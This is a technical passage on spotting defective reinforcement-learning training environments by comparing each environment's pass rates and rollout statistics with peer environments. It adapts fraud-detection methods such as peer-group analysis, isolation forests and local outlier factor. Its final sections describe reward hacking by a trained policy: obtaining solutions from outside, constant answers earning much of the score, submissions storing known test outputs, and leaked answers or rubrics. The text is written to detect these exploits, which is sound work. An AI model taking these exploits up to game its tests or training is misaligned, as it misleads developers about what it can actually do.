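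A bank could instead compare each customer only with that customer's own past. In *Mining personal banking data to detect fraud*, Hand (2007) points out that this causes false alarms just before Christmas, when ordinary customers spend unusually. In *Behavioral Fraud Mitigation through Trend Offsets*, Kancherla, Venkata and Verma (2008) warn that many legitimate accounts change their pattern in November and December. If a customer's peers also spend more in December, the increase is no longer suspicious. Many pass rates can similarly shift at once during a training run, for example when the developer changes the turn limit or the learning rate.

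### The method on payment cards

Weston, Adams and colleagues (2007), in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group analysis*, tested the method on four months of real credit card data. Card transactions happen at irregular times, so the researchers first had to turn each account's record into summaries of the same periods. The procedure was:

1. Divide the first three months into eight equal windows. For each account and window, calculate the mean amount spent, the number of transactions and the entropy of the merchant categories. The entropy is low if the customer always buys from the same kind of shop and high if the purchases are varied.
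2. Standardise each window by "whitening" it. This rescales the measures so that, across all accounts, they have equal variance and no correlation with one another. Otherwise, a window in which accounts happened to vary widely would dominate the matching.
3. Treat each account's history as a point with 24 coordinates, for three measures in eight windows. The account's peers are the k accounts with the nearest points.
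4. At midnight on each day of the fourth month, summarise the account's last seven days and measure its distance from its peers' summaries of the same days.
5. Flag the account if the distance exceeds a threshold.

The distance in step 4 is the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((y − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (y − μ))

Here y is the list of the account's current measures, and μ is the mean of its peers' measures. C is the covariance matrix, which records how much each measure varies among the peers and how the measures vary together. With one measure, D is the number of standard deviations between the account and its peers' mean. *Enhancing Claim Classification with Feature Extraction from Anomaly-Detection-Derived Routine and Peculiarity Profiles* (2022) notes that straight-line distance is unsuitable when the measures have different scales. For example, an amount in pounds would affect the distance far more than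 a number of transactions.

With two measures, the formula becomes

D² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

where z₁ and z₂ are the distances from the peers' means in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between the measures. Suppose an environment's peers tend to have lower pass rates when their rollouts are longer, with r = −0.8. An environment with a pass rate 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and a rollout length 1.5 below it fits that pattern, and D is 1.6. If both measures are 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, D is 4.7. The policy is failing quickly there, perhaps because the sandbox crashes. Neither measure would have looked alarming alone.

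### What the card experiment found

The experiment used accounts that had more than 80 transactions and no fraud in the first three months. Hand counts 4,159 of them, of which 241 (5.8%) suffered fraud in the fourth month. Each account had 100 peers. The researchers also tried windows of one, three, five and 14 days for the daily test. A shorter window is more sensitive to new transactions but contains fewer transactions overall.

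Weston and colleagues ran a second detector, with all the other accounts as peers, to check whether their method was only finding accounts that were unusual in the whole population. They concluded that peer groups caught frauds that were not outliers in the whole population. When both detectors raised the same number of flags, the differences in the share of frauds they missed were small enough to plot on a scale from −0.1 to 0.1. A developer should therefore expect peer groups to find some additional defects, but should still look for environments that are unusual overall.

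### An example with eleven environments

Frozen checkpoints make it easy to align environments in time, because a developer runs every environment on the same version of the policy. Suppose the developer has measured eleven environments at steps 0, 50, 100 and 150, and lowered the turn limit between steps 100 and 150. The developer uses the first three checkpoints to choose peers for one target environment, and the fourth to test that environment. The pass rates below are invented.

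| Environment | Step 0 (%) | Step 50 (%) | Step 100 (%) | Distance from target's history | Step 150 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 12 | 20 | 30 | – | 31 |
| A | 11 | 19 | 28 | 0.18 | 20 |
| B | 13 | 21 | 31 | 0.14 | 23 |
| C | 12 | 22 | 32 | 0.19 | 22 |
| D | 14 | 20 | 29 | 0.20 | 19 |
| E | 11 | 21 | 31 | 0.15 | 24 |
| F | 27 | 29 | 31 | 1.25 | 26 |
| G | 4 | 6 | 9 | 2.87 | 6 |
| H | 33 | 40 | 47 | 2.08 | 38 |
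| I | 38 | 47 | 55 | 2.65 | 44 |
| J | 50 | 58 | 66 | 3.62 | 57 |

To calculate the distances, the developer converts the pass rates to logits and divides the logits at each checkpoint by their standard deviation across all eleven environments. With only one measure, whitening requires nothing more than this division. The distance between two histories is the square root of the sum of the three squared differences. Environments A to E are very close to the target, and the next closest, F, is much further away. F had almost the same pass rate as the target at step 100, but it started far higher and learned more slowly.

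At step 150, the five peers have a mean logit of −1.29, or about 22%, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The target's logit is −0.80, so D is 4.0.

The other comparisons would miss this. The target is only 0.3 standard deviations from the mean of all ten other environments. It also looks normal compared with its own past, since its pass rate rose from 30% to 31%. A developer who compared every environment with its own past would investigate the other ten, whose pass rates fell because the policy had fewer turns.

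The target may have avoided the fall for an innocent reason, such as having tasks that never needed many turns. The developer can check how many of the target's rollouts used to reach the old turn limit. If many did, the policy has found a much quicker way to pass, and someone should read the new rollouts to see whether it is legitimate.

### When shared changes cancel out

The main advantage of this method is that it cancels out changes that affect an environment and its peers alike, as changes to the policy or the optimiser often do. If such a change shifts every logit by c, the target's logit and the peers' mean both move by c, so the difference between them stays the same. The developer doesn't need to know how large the shift was, or even that it happened.

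But environments can respond differently to the same change. If the target shifts by a × c and its peers by b × c on average, a gap of (a − b) × c remains. When Zarov and colleagues raised the time limit from two hours to just over five, a long build could benefit while a ten-minute repair probably gained nothing. They also trained on most environments with an objective called CISPO, but for some long-horizon environments, with goals such as maximising wealth, they used one that makes the policy more cautious about ruin. A change to the second objective's settings would directly affect only those environments, so peers should share an objective where possible.

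Matching environments on their past curves helps if those curves cover a similar change, because environments that responded differently to it will have different curves. In the example, the turn limit had not changed before step 100, so the target's past curve could not show how sensitive it was to the limit.

All environments must also use the same time axis. Here it should be the training step, not the number of rollouts in each environment, because a change that affects the environments together happens at a particular step.

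Rollouts from the training log are harder to align than frozen checkpoints. Zarov and colleagues let rollouts continue while they updated the policy, and they set no limit on how far behind a rollout could fall. A five-hour rollout could therefore begin with one version of the policy and finish with a much later one. If the developer sorts rollouts by finish time, environments with long rollouts will seem to respond late to every change. Sorting by starting step is better, though some actions will still come from later versions.

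### Checking whether the peers are good enough

Every environment has five nearest neighbours, even if none of them is near. Weston and colleagues measure the quality of a peer group by the average squared distance between the target and its peers:

q_t = (1/k) × Σ (y_t − x_i,t)ᵀ (y_t − x_i,t)

Here y_t contains the target's whitened measures in window t, and x_i,t contains those of peer i. Q is the average of q_t over all windows, and a small Q means the peers followed the target closely.

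In the example, Q is 0.01 for the target and 2.3 for environment J, whose five nearest neighbours include B and C. After whitening, two environments picked at random have an expected squared distance of 2 per measure, so J's peers follow it no better than random environments would, and J belongs in the "no adequate peers" category.

The developer should calculate Q only from the period used for matching. If the calculation included step 150, the target's sudden departure would raise its Q, and a quality filter might remove the environment that needed attention.

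An environment like J can still be compared with its own past. Kancherla and colleagues added comparisons with each account's previous month to a card issuer's existing rules. The added comparisons saved 15% more money from fraud while keeping false alarms to about 15 legitimate accounts for each fraudulent one. An analyst wrote those rules using knowledge of the business, and a developer would similarly have to allow for known changes to the training run.

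### When a peer has the same fault

Suppose environment E has the same exploit as the target and also ends at 31% instead of 24%. The peers' standard deviation doubles to 0.25, and the target's distance falls from 4.0 to 1.7. This is another example of masking, to which the Mahalanobis distance is vulnerable because it uses an ordinary mean and covariance.

Weston and colleagues reduce the problem by not using an account as a peer on days when it has departed from its own peers. For each target, they keep the 75% of peers closest to their own peer groups and calculate the mean and covariance from those. An account excluded one day can return later.

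With five peers, the nearest equivalent is to keep four. In the example, A to E and the target are all one another's nearest neighbours. The peers' distances from their own groups are 1.0 for A, 0.2 for B, 0.4 for C, 1.3 for D and 1.7 for E. Removing E, which has the largest distance, raises the target's distance to 4.8, so the target stands out again.

This rule always removes some peers, even if all of them are sound. The remaining peers are more alike than they should be, which makes the distances larger, so the threshold should come from simulations that remove peers in the same way. The rule also works only if a minority of the peers are faulty. If A, B and C had the exploit too, their distances from one another would be small and the rule would remove D.

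### What k can mean with 150 environments

The card experiment used 100 peers, about 2.4% of the accounts. Neither the number nor the percentage can simply be reused for Avalon-M1's 147 environments, because 2.4% would be three or four environments and 100 would be about two thirds of the training mix.

The choice of peers matters a lot in this example. D is 4.0 with five peers. Adding F as the sixth lowers it to 3.0, and adding H as the seventh lowers it to 1.1, which makes the target look normal. *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Explainable Health Care Fraud Detection* makes the same argument about choosing peers for hospitals.

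That paper (2022) warns that a fixed number of peers can bring in distant hospitals and distort the group's averages, so it uses a similarity threshold and lets group size vary. *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group Analysis*, a conference abstract by Weston, Hand and colleagues, also mentions a way to choose the number of peers automatically for each account.

A similarity threshold suits environments better than a fixed k, but it will leave some of them with very few peers. Estimates of the mean and covariance are uncertain when there are few peers, so the distance D has to be larger to indicate an outlier. The table shows the value of D that a sound environment would exceed 5% of the time if it and its peers came from the same normal distribution.

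| Peers | One measure | Two measures | Three measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

Using the three measures from card accounts weakens the test only slightly with 100 peers, but makes it almost useless with five. With three peers or fewer, the covariance matrix for three measures can't be inverted, so D can't be calculated. A developer with about five peers per environment should test one measure at a time, and about ten peers are enough for two. The environment that was failing quickly, with a distance of 4.7 on two measures, would exceed the threshold with ten peers but not with five.

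The developer can also estimate the spread from the whole training mix. They calculate how far each environment is from its own peers' mean and use the typical size of those differences as the standard deviation for every environment. If the spread is estimated well, the threshold for one measure and five peers falls from 3.0 to about 2.1. This method assumes that all peer groups follow their targets about equally well, so the estimate should leave out environments with a high Q.

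Even a correct 5% threshold would flag about seven environments at every checkpoint if all 147 were sound. As with robust z-scores, it is more practical to rank the distances and inspect the largest first.

### Environments that the policy did not visit

Weston and colleagues did not test a card account on days when it had no transactions, and they chose each account's peers from the nearest accounts that had been active at least once in the seven-day window. As a result, their method never flags a long period of inactivity as suspicious.

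Frozen checkpoints avoid this problem, but the training log between checkpoints will often have gaps. If the sampler chose all 147 Avalon-M1 environments equally often, a step with 200 groups would miss about a quarter of them. A window of 25 steps would give each environment about 34 groups on average but would take longer to reveal a sudden change.

When an environment has no current pass rate, the developer should record "not tested" rather than reuse its last known rate. The policy has changed since then, so reusing the old rate would make the environment seem to fall behind its peers whenever they improved. The developer should also replace untested peers with the next nearest active environments, provided those are still similar enough.

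The gaps also follow a pattern, because the sampler that Zarov and colleagues used picks environments more often when their rewards are changing. An environment full of impossible tasks has a flat reward, so it is sampled less often and the log contains less evidence about it. The environments that appear in a short window therefore tend to have strong trends, which makes a stable environment look slow by comparison. The developer should track how long each environment has gone untested and run extra rollouts on the neglected ones with a frozen checkpoint.

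### Environments that were faulty from the first step

The greatest weakness of peer group analysis is that it assumes past behavior was normal. Weston and colleagues could use the bank's fraud records to choose accounts with no fraud in the first three months, but a developer has no such records for a new environment.

An environment that the policy exploits from the start, like the 24% build with an early exploit, will match environments that are easy without an exploit. An environment with many impossible tasks will match environments that are difficult but solvable.

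However, a fault can exist long before it affects the pass rate. A weak test suite, for example, doesn't distort the pass rate until the policy learns to exploit it, so the early history can still be a fair basis for choosing peers. The method can then detect when the policy finds the exploit. It is much less useful for faults that affect the pass rate from the start, such as missing files and wrong reference answers.

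One alternative is to match environments on the results of a different model with fixed weights. Suppose an exploit gives the policy a pass rate of 15% on a long build at the first checkpoint, while an older model that doesn't find the exploit passes 1% of the time. The older model's result would put the environment among other difficult builds, where 15% is unusual. A weaker model is often better because it tends to find fewer exploits. In Rajan's audit, the stronger attacker could exploit more than twice as many tasks as the weaker one. Using several fixed models gives each environment several coordinates for matching, much as the eight windows did for card accounts.

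This doesn't help if the fault affects every model in the same way. For example, all models fail an impossible task, and all can benefit if the instructions contain the answer.

Declared attributes, such as the type of task and an expert's estimate of its length, do not depend on any model's success. Weston and colleagues mention that fraud analysts sometimes know the peers in advance. Employees with the same job description form a natural group, and an IBM system for detecting health care fraud grouped providers by location and specialty. Attributes also work for environments that join late and have no history. But they are cruder than curves, so the peers will vary more and only larger departures will stand out.

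A sensible compromise is to select candidates by their attributes and then choose those with the most similar curves. If no candidate has a similar curve, the developer should check the environment before searching more widely, because an early fault may be the reason.

Updating the peers during a run requires the same care. In the card experiment, the peer groups came from the first three months and the tests from the fourth. If the developer in the example chose new peers after step 150 and included that checkpoint in the match, the match would start to favour environments that had also held steady. After a few more checkpoints, the target could have a new set of close peers and a small distance. The developer should keep the original peers for any environment with an unexplained flag, and replace them only after someone has found the cause.

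## Combining several measures with isolation forests and local density

Peer group analysis can test two or three measures together, but a developer may have more, such as learning speed, rollout length, crash rate and the share of rollouts that end at the most common score. An environment can have an unusual combination of values even when each value looks ordinary by itself, as with the environment that was failing quickly.

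Suppose an environment's pass rate equals its peers' median, but the policy learned 2.1 standard deviations faster there than in the peers, and its rollouts are 2.2 standard deviations shorter. No measure reaches the cut-off of 3.5 for robust z-scores. If learning speed and rollout length are unrelated in sound environments, about one sound environment in 100 would be this unusual on the two measures together, so a set of 147 would contain one or two. But if the two usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.6, because the policy improves by working longer on each task, the Mahalanobis distance is 4.8, and only about one sound environment in 100,000 would be as unusual. An exploit could produce this pattern, since a policy that has found one can skip the work and still pass.

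The Mahalanobis distance suits measures that vary together along a straight line. It is less reliable when the environments without faults form a curve or several separate groups. Isolation forests and local outlier factor don't assume a particular shape.

### How an isolation forest works

Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008) introduced the isolation forest, which relies on the fact that random cuts usually separate an unusual case from the rest sooner than an ordinary one. For training environments, the procedure would be:

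1. Draw a random subsample of the environments.
2. Pick one measure at random, then pick a random value between the lowest and highest in the subsample. Split the environments at that value.
3. Repeat step 2 within each part until every environment is alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth.
4. Count the splits between the top of the tree and each environment. This is the path length, h.
5. Build many trees, often 100, and average each environment's path lengths.

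The score is

s = 2^(−E(h) / c(n)), with c(n) = 2H_(n−1) − 2(n − 1)/n

E(h) is the average path length, n is the subsample size, and H_(n−1) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1). The term c(n) comes from the theory of binary search trees and is a typical path length for n cases.

If every tree uses all 147 environments of a run like Avalon-M1, H_146 is 5.564 and c is 11.13 − 1.99, or 9.14. An environment with an average path of 4 scores 2^(−4/9.14), or 0.74. One with an average path of 9.14 scores 0.5, and longer paths score less. With subsamples of 64, c falls to 7.49 and an average path of 4 scores 0.69, so using the total number of environments in the formula is a mistake when the trees use fewer.

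The usual subsample size is 256, which is more environments than a developer is likely to have. Smaller subsamples can be useful because they reduce masking. If 12 of the 147 environments share an exploit and have similar measures, they may mask one another by looking like a small normal family. A subsample of 32 would include only two or three of them on average, and these would be easier to isolate.

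In *RIFT*, Szalai and Horváth (2026) observed this effect with a related method that also combines many trees. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On mammography data with tight clumps of anomalies, reducing the sample from 256 cases per tree to four raised the AUC from 0.859 to 0.914. On satellite data, the same reduction lowered the AUC from 0.677 to 0.611.

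### What a forest finds easy

*Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact formula for a case's average path length on a single measure, for trees that use all the data and have no depth limit. In this formula, each gap between neighbouring values adds its width divided by the distance from the case to the far end of the gap. Wide gaps close to the case therefore add the most, but no gap adds more than 1.

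Among the eleven bug-fixing environments from the robust z-score example, the leaking one is at 71%. The gap nearest to it (from 66% to 71%) adds 5/5, or 1. The next gap (from 38% to 66%) adds 28/33, or 0.85, and the other eight gaps add 0.44 in total.

| Pass rate (%) | Average path | Forest score | Robust z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 (leak) | 2.3 | 0.68 | 4.5 |
| 66 (leak) | 2.5 | 0.65 | 3.9 |
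| 19 | 2.9 | 0.61 | −1.3 |
| 31 | 5.5 | 0.39 | 0 |

The forest ranks the leaks first and second, but the environment at 19%, which is sound, is close behind. The lowest and highest values are always easier to isolate, because a tree only has to cut them off on one side. An anomaly in the middle needs a cut on both sides, and Zheng and colleagues show that the gaps around it must be wider when there are more normal cases. A forest is therefore a poor replacement for robust z-scores when there is only one measure.

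The scores also lack a natural cut-off. A score of 0.61 doesn't correspond to any particular rate of false flags. *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method* (Pelletier, 2024) proves that the method can find geometrically isolated points, but describes its statistical properties as little understood. A developer should therefore use the scores to rank environments.

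### Comparing local densities

Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues proposed the local outlier factor (LOF) in *LOF* (2000). It compares the density of cases around a given case with the density around that case's neighbours, and is meant for data in which some groups are denser than others.

For each environment p, the method finds the k nearest others on the chosen measures. It then calculates a "reachability distance" to each neighbour o:

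reach(p, o) = max(distance from o to its own k-th neighbour, distance from p to o)

Taking the larger of the two distances stops tiny distances from making the result erratic. The local density of p is 1 divided by the average reachability distance to its k neighbours. LOF is the average density of those neighbours divided by the density of p.

A LOF near 1 means that p is about as densely surrounded as its neighbours are. Suppose the typical reachability distance is 0.1 in a tight family and 0.5 in a loose one. An environment at 0.5 from its nearest neighbours has a LOF of about 5 if they belong to the tight family and about 1 if they belong to the loose one. A single distance threshold would flag the environment in both cases or in neither.

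Breunig and colleagues recommend a k of at least 10, and found that 10 to 20 worked well on most of their datasets. They suggest trying a range of k and ranking each case by its highest LOF. With k set to 10, a whole family of eight environments may look unusual, because each has at least three neighbours from other families. In one of their examples, all the members of a group of ten were strong outliers for k between 10 and 35. Saturated environments can also cause problems, because an environment's density becomes infinite if k others have exactly the same values as it does.

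LOF also chooses neighbours by the values under test, so the 24% build could have bug-fixing environments as its neighbours and get a LOF near 1. LOF therefore cannot replace peer groups, but it can be a useful second check when the developer doesn't trust the family labels, because it doesn't use them.

Szalai and Horváth compared both methods with two simpler ones, HBOS and ECOD, which score each measure separately and then combine the scores. The table gives the AUC on three artificial datasets and the average AUC on real benchmark datasets of up to 20,000 cases.

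| Method | Two crossed groups | Groups of unequal density | Anomalies in one tight cluster | Real datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.995 | 0.961 | 0.956 | 0.756 |
| LOF | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.365 | 0.648 |
| HBOS | 0.324 | 0.432 | 0.947 | 0.730 |
| ECOD | 0.526 | 0.656 | 0.983 | 0.721 |

HBOS and ECOD failed on the crossed groups, where the anomalies are unusual mainly in their combination of values. LOF was perfect when the groups had unequal densities, but worse than guessing when the anomalies formed a cluster of more than k points. Several environments with the same fault could form such a cluster, so the isolation forest is the safer first choice. On the real datasets, however, its advantage over the simple methods was small.

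### Rare families and defective members

The most serious mistake with an isolation forest is to run it on the raw measures of all environments at once, because it will then mostly flag environments from rare families.

Suppose 139 of the 147 environments have average rollouts of 2 to 30 minutes, and the other eight are simulations of running a company, with rollouts of 280 to 300 minutes. If a tree first splits on rollout length, there is an 84% chance that the cut falls between 30 and 280 minutes and separates the eight simulations from the rest. Isolating each simulation then takes about 3.4 more splits on average, for a total path of 4.4 and a score of 0.71. Trees that begin with another measure may need more splits, but the simulations will still tend to rank near the top even if all eight are sound.

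The bug-fixing environment with fast learning and short rollouts would rank much lower. Its six-minute rollouts are short for its family but unremarkable in a range from 2 to 300 minutes.

To fix this, the developer gives the forest each environment's deviations from its peers. The developer first converts pass rates to logits and durations to logarithms. Then, for each measure, they subtract the median of the peers, leaving out the environment itself, and divide by the spread of sound environments. The table compares the bug-fixing environment with one of the simulations, with the peers' medians in brackets.

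| Measure | Bug fixing | Deviation | Simulation | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 30% (30%) | 0 | 6% (5%) | 0.5 |
| Learning speed, logits per 1,000 rollouts | 0.30 (0.16) | 2.1 | 0.02 (0.03) | −0.1 |
| Rollout length, minutes | 6 (14) | −2.2 | 290 (285) | 0 |

When the environments are compared by their deviations, the simulation is close to the centre and the bug-fixing environment is near the edge. The developer can also put all the environments into one forest, because a deviation of 2 means roughly the same thing in every family. A separate forest for each family would often have only five or ten environments.

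For small peer groups, the spread should again be estimated from the whole training mix or from families with similar variation. Environments without adequate peers should be left out of the isolation forest, because filling their missing deviations with zeros would make them look more normal than any other environment.

Changing the units of a measure, such as from minutes to seconds, does not affect an isolation forest, because the random cuts scale with the measure's range. It does affect LOF, which uses distances, so all measures need a common scale before LOF is applied.

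Deviations can't reveal a fault that a whole family shares. An isolation forest run on the raw measures may pick out such a family, and the developer can keep its results as a separate list of unusual families.

### Evidence from insurance and card fraud

*Outlier-based Health Insurance Fraud Detection for U.S. Medicaid Data*, by Thornton, van Capelleveen and colleagues, combined measures with a simple count. It compared about 360 dentists on 14 measures, leaving out specialists to make the group more uniform. Each measure had its own outlier test, such as a regression or a boxplot, and a dentist's score was the number of tests that flagged the dentist.

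Of the 360 dentists, 35 had at least two flags and 17 had at least three. Fraud experts reviewed those 17 and judged that at least 12, or 71%, should go to audit immediately. If each test independently flagged 1% of honest dentists, we would expect only about 0.1 dentists to get three or more flags, so chance alone cannot explain the result. But the experts didn't review dentists with fewer flags, so the study does not show how many cases the method missed. *Outlier detection in healthcare fraud* (Van Capelleveen, Poel and colleagues, 2016) later presented the dental case in an accounting journal.

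A much larger study, *Can Machine Learning Target Health Care Fraud?* (Shekhar, Leder-Luis and Akoglu, 2025), ranked 2,207 US hospitals using their Medicare claims for 2017. Five of its eight rankings came from detectors, including an isolation forest, applied to the frequencies of more than 40,000 diagnosis and procedure codes. Two more compared each hospital's billing with that of its peers, and the last used regression to find unexplained spending. The study merged the eight rankings by instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the weakest candidate until one has a majority.

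To check the result, they looked for the hospitals in US Department of Justice press releases about fraud. The department had named about one hospital in 12 overall, but 21 of the top 50 in the merged ranking, 4.9 times the overall rate. In two further tests, the improvement was threefold when they excluded patients with private Medicare plans, and 1.4-fold when they used only claims that began in an emergency room.

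This is good evidence for combining several views of the same hospitals, but it does not show how much the forest contributed, and the forest did not use deviations from peers. The merged ranking also picked out urban hospitals almost exclusively. Fraud may be more common in cities, or urban hospitals may have unusual codes. The department also names urban hospitals more often, so part of the match could come from this shared tilt toward urban hospitals.

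*Medicare Fraud Detection Using Machine Learning Methods* (Bauder and Khoshgoftaar, 2017) compared supervised, unsupervised and hybrid methods on Medicare data with known offenders. *An evaluation of Unsupervised Machine Learning Algorithms for Detecting Fraud and Abuse* (Da Rosa, 2018) compared five unsupervised methods, including isolation forest and LOF, on Medicare data for providers from 2012 to 2015. The fraud labels came from a federal list of excluded providers. LOF performed best, although its average was low in Szalai and Horváth's benchmark. The better method evidently depends on the data, so neither result shows whether isolation forest or LOF would work better for training environments.

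Payment card data offer less reason to use an isolation forest. On the benchmark's card fraud dataset, the forest had an AUC of 0.950, about the same as HBOS (0.954) and ECOD (0.950), which score each measure separately.

*Off-the-peg and bespoke classifiers for fraud detection* (Juszczak, Adams and colleagues, 2008) used two large sets of bank data to compare two kinds of methods for detecting card fraud: one-class methods, which are trained without examples of fraud, and methods trained on both legitimate and fraudulent cases. Similarly, a developer who has audited some environments could build the forest only from those that passed, then score the rest. This would prevent undetected defects from affecting what the forest treats as normal, but it requires enough audited environments in every important family.

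### Which measures to include

Adding measures gives an isolation forest more chances to detect a defect, but it also reduces the influence of each measure. If an environment is extreme on only one of ten measures, nine in ten splits use measures where it looks normal. Liu and colleagues report that isolation forests work well even with many irrelevant measures, especially on large datasets. It would be unwise to rely on that result with only 147 environments.

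Thornton and colleagues warn that with hundreds of measures, every provider will look like an outlier on some of them. They started with more than 100 and cut the list to 15 before the study. Three to six measures is a sensible number for environments, and each should have a plausible link to a defect.

Correlated measures can give one property too much weight in an isolation forest. Suppose the developer includes five measures: momentum, change in logit pass rate, the slope of a fitted curve, rollout length and crash rate. The first three all describe learning speed, so about 60% of the splits will use one of them, and the ranking will mostly reflect learning speed. To avoid this, the developer should keep only one measure of each property.

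When two properties, such as learning speed and rollout length, are strongly correlated, an environment can have an unusual combination of values without being extreme on either. An isolation forest may need many cuts to separate such an environment because it cuts along one measure at a time. The Mahalanobis distance handles this case better because it accounts for the correlation. The deviations from all 147 environments provide enough data to estimate the correlations between a few measures, preferably by a method that resists outliers.

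### Different seeds, different rankings

An isolation forest makes random choices, so two runs on the same data give slightly different scores. Szalai and Horváth ran it with ten random seeds on each dataset, and the AUC typically varied by about 2%. A single environment's rank can vary more than that.

If an environment's path length varies between trees with a standard deviation of 2.5 splits, the average over 100 trees has a standard error of 0.25. At an average path length of 4, an error of that size moves the score by about 0.014 in either direction, so environments with scores of 0.74 and 0.73 could easily swap ranks. With 2,500 trees, the standard error falls to 0.05. Zheng and colleagues also found that the error fell rapidly between 100 and 1,000 trees. Trees take little compute to build for so few environments, so the developer can use several thousand and save the random seed with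 the results.

More trees cannot correct errors in the measurements, however. To see how much these errors affect the ranking, the developer can add random noise to each measure, in proportion to its standard error, and rerun the forest several times. If an environment is in the top ten in only half of the runs, it needs more rollouts before anyone spends a day investigating it.

### Explaining a score to a reviewer

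A reviewer can't tell from a score of 0.74 what to look for. The simplest explanation is a list of the environment's deviations along with the original values, such as "rollouts take six minutes, while those of its peers take 14". An investigator can start work from a specific fact like this. In the Medicaid study, for example, one dentist had billed almost 20% of all procedures, about 140, to a single tooth, while no other tooth appeared more than 27 times.

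To find which measures produced the score, the developer can set one deviation at a time to zero, score the environment again with the same forest, and record how far the score falls. This can mislead when the score depends on a combination of two measures, because setting either deviation to zero may remove most of the effect.

Shapley values deal with this by averaging a measure's effect over every possible set of the other measures. With five measures there are only 32 sets, so the developer can calculate the values exactly. Shekhar and colleagues had far too many codes for an exact calculation, so they trained a second model to predict the anomaly scores from the codes and used approximate Shapley values to explain that model. Their peer comparison was easier to explain because its score was the extra amount, in dollars, that a hospital billed per claim.

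An explanation can be wrong, so it is worth testing on cases with a known answer. *Function Based Isolation Forest (FuBIF)* (2025) uses artificial data in which 100 of 1,100 points are anomalous in only the first of six measures. Such data can reveal biases in how a forest chooses its cuts. A developer can similarly change one measure of a sound environment and check that the explanation identifies that measure.

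### When a simple total is enough

The developer can often combine the deviations without a forest. Using the largest deviation is the best choice when a defect is likely to affect one measure strongly. If five measures follow a normal distribution, 147 sound environments will produce on average only about 0.3 deviations beyond 3.5 in either direction, so a cutoff of 3.5 should produce few false flags. This method would miss the bug-fixing environment, whose largest deviation is 2.2.

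The sum of squares is better when a defect affects several measures moderately. For the bug-fixing environment, the sum is 0² + 2.1² + 2.2², or 9.3. If the three measures are independent, about four sound environments out of 147 would score at least as high, so this one would rank near the top of the list but would not stand out.

If the developer expects exploits to make learning faster and rollouts shorter, the natural total is the learning speed deviation minus the rollout length deviation, which is 2.1 − (−2.2) = 4.3. A plain sum would be useless here because the two deviations almost cancel out. With the correlation of 0.6 from the original example, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.89 in sound environments, so this environment is 4.8 standard deviations out. The subtraction works as well here as the Mahalanobis distance, and any reviewer can understand it.

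A directed total like this only finds the pattern that the developer had in mind. An environment with slow learning and unusually long rollouts would get a low total, even though its tasks might be broken. A reasonable approach is to define a few directed totals for known kinds of defect, rank the environments on each, and use an isolation forest on the same deviations to look for combinations that nobody anticipated. If the forest's top ten environments are already at the top of the simpler lists, the developer can leave the forest out.

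## Testing the comparison on known defects

All of these methods assume that a defect makes an environment differ from its peers. The best public evidence of what real defects do is the audit Zarov and colleagues carried out while training Avalon-M1. They merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. They had also audited the environments before training, but many kinds of defect first appeared in the policy's rollouts rather than in code review.

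Every one to three days, they checked between 10,000 and 100,000 rollouts. Software searched the logs for impossible results (such as two final scores for one rollout), crashes, and text that suggested cheating. For each environment, they also looked for clusters of identical scores and worked out what the three best rollouts had actually produced. None of these checks compares one environment with another, so they leave open which of the defects a peer comparison would have detected.

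### Three exploits and their scores

In one code environment, the policy obtained the solution from outside in 24 of 66 rollouts. Those rollouts averaged 0.58 and the other 42 averaged 0.05, so the environment's mean was about 0.24.

Whether 0.24 looks suspicious depends on the peers. If we treat it as a pass rate and its peers have pass rates of 5%, it is 1.8 logits above them. That gap is about four times the spread among the bug-fixing environments in the robust z-score example. But those bug-fixing environments had a median pass rate of about 30%, so 24% would look ordinary among them.

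Learning speed might not reveal the exploit either. Suppose the mean rose from 0.05 to 0.24 during the run because the policy used the exploit more and more. That is a gain of 1.8 logits, while the nine sound environments in the same example gained between 0.6 and 1.3. Compared with those nine alone, the gain has a robust z-score of about 2.2, below the usual cut-off of 3.5. Both measures could therefore miss an exploit used in more than a third of rollouts.

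In a second environment, 53 of 225 rollouts scored exactly 28.74, which is the score for giving the same answer to every case and 75% of the best honest score. Such a cluster can be easy to miss in the mean. If the other 172 rollouts averaged 20, the cluster would raise the mean only to 22.1. The share of rollouts at the most common score, 24% here, would stand out if the peers' scores were well spread.

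A developer can find some of these faults without running the model. In an environment that tests cryptographic code, Zarov and colleagues simulated a program that guessed at random. It would have scored about 12,200, eight times the score of a partial reference solution.

The third case is an environment where the policy writes a compiler. One rollout scored 1,247 by storing the expected outputs of known test programs, while the best legitimate score was 289. If one rollout in 100 did this and the others averaged 150, the mean would be 161, a rise that is easy to overlook, but the best score would stand out at more than four times the legitimate record. Recording each environment's best score next to its best known legitimate score is worthwhile because a single success of this kind gets a very large advantage in training and can spread quickly.

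Some defects are too small for any comparison of averages to detect. Rajan examined 873 rollouts from the training data of a coding model. All had passed their tests with a patch that differed from the reference fix, and another model reviewed the patches and judged 6.9% of them wrong. If 6.9% of the passes in an environment with a 30% pass rate are wrong, the rate of correct solutions is about 28%. The difference is 0.10 logits, a quarter of the normal spread among the bug-fixing environments.

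### Which defects would show?

The table lists the types of defect that Zarov and colleagues fixed and how many environments had each. An environment can have several types. The last two columns are judgements based on how each defect works, not measurements from the audit. These judgements assume that the defect affects many rollouts and that the peers don't share it.

| Defect | Environments | Pass rate or score | Learning speed |
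|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, rubrics or hidden test names leak to the policy | 60 | High | Fast, once the policy uses the leak |
| The policy can recover the solution from files or the network | 14 | High | Fast, once discovered |
| Existing software does work that the policy should do | 15 | High | Fast, once discovered |
| The submission stores known answers | 2 | Little change while rare | Fast if it spreads |
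| A constant answer earns much of the score | 16 | High | Fast at first, then flat |
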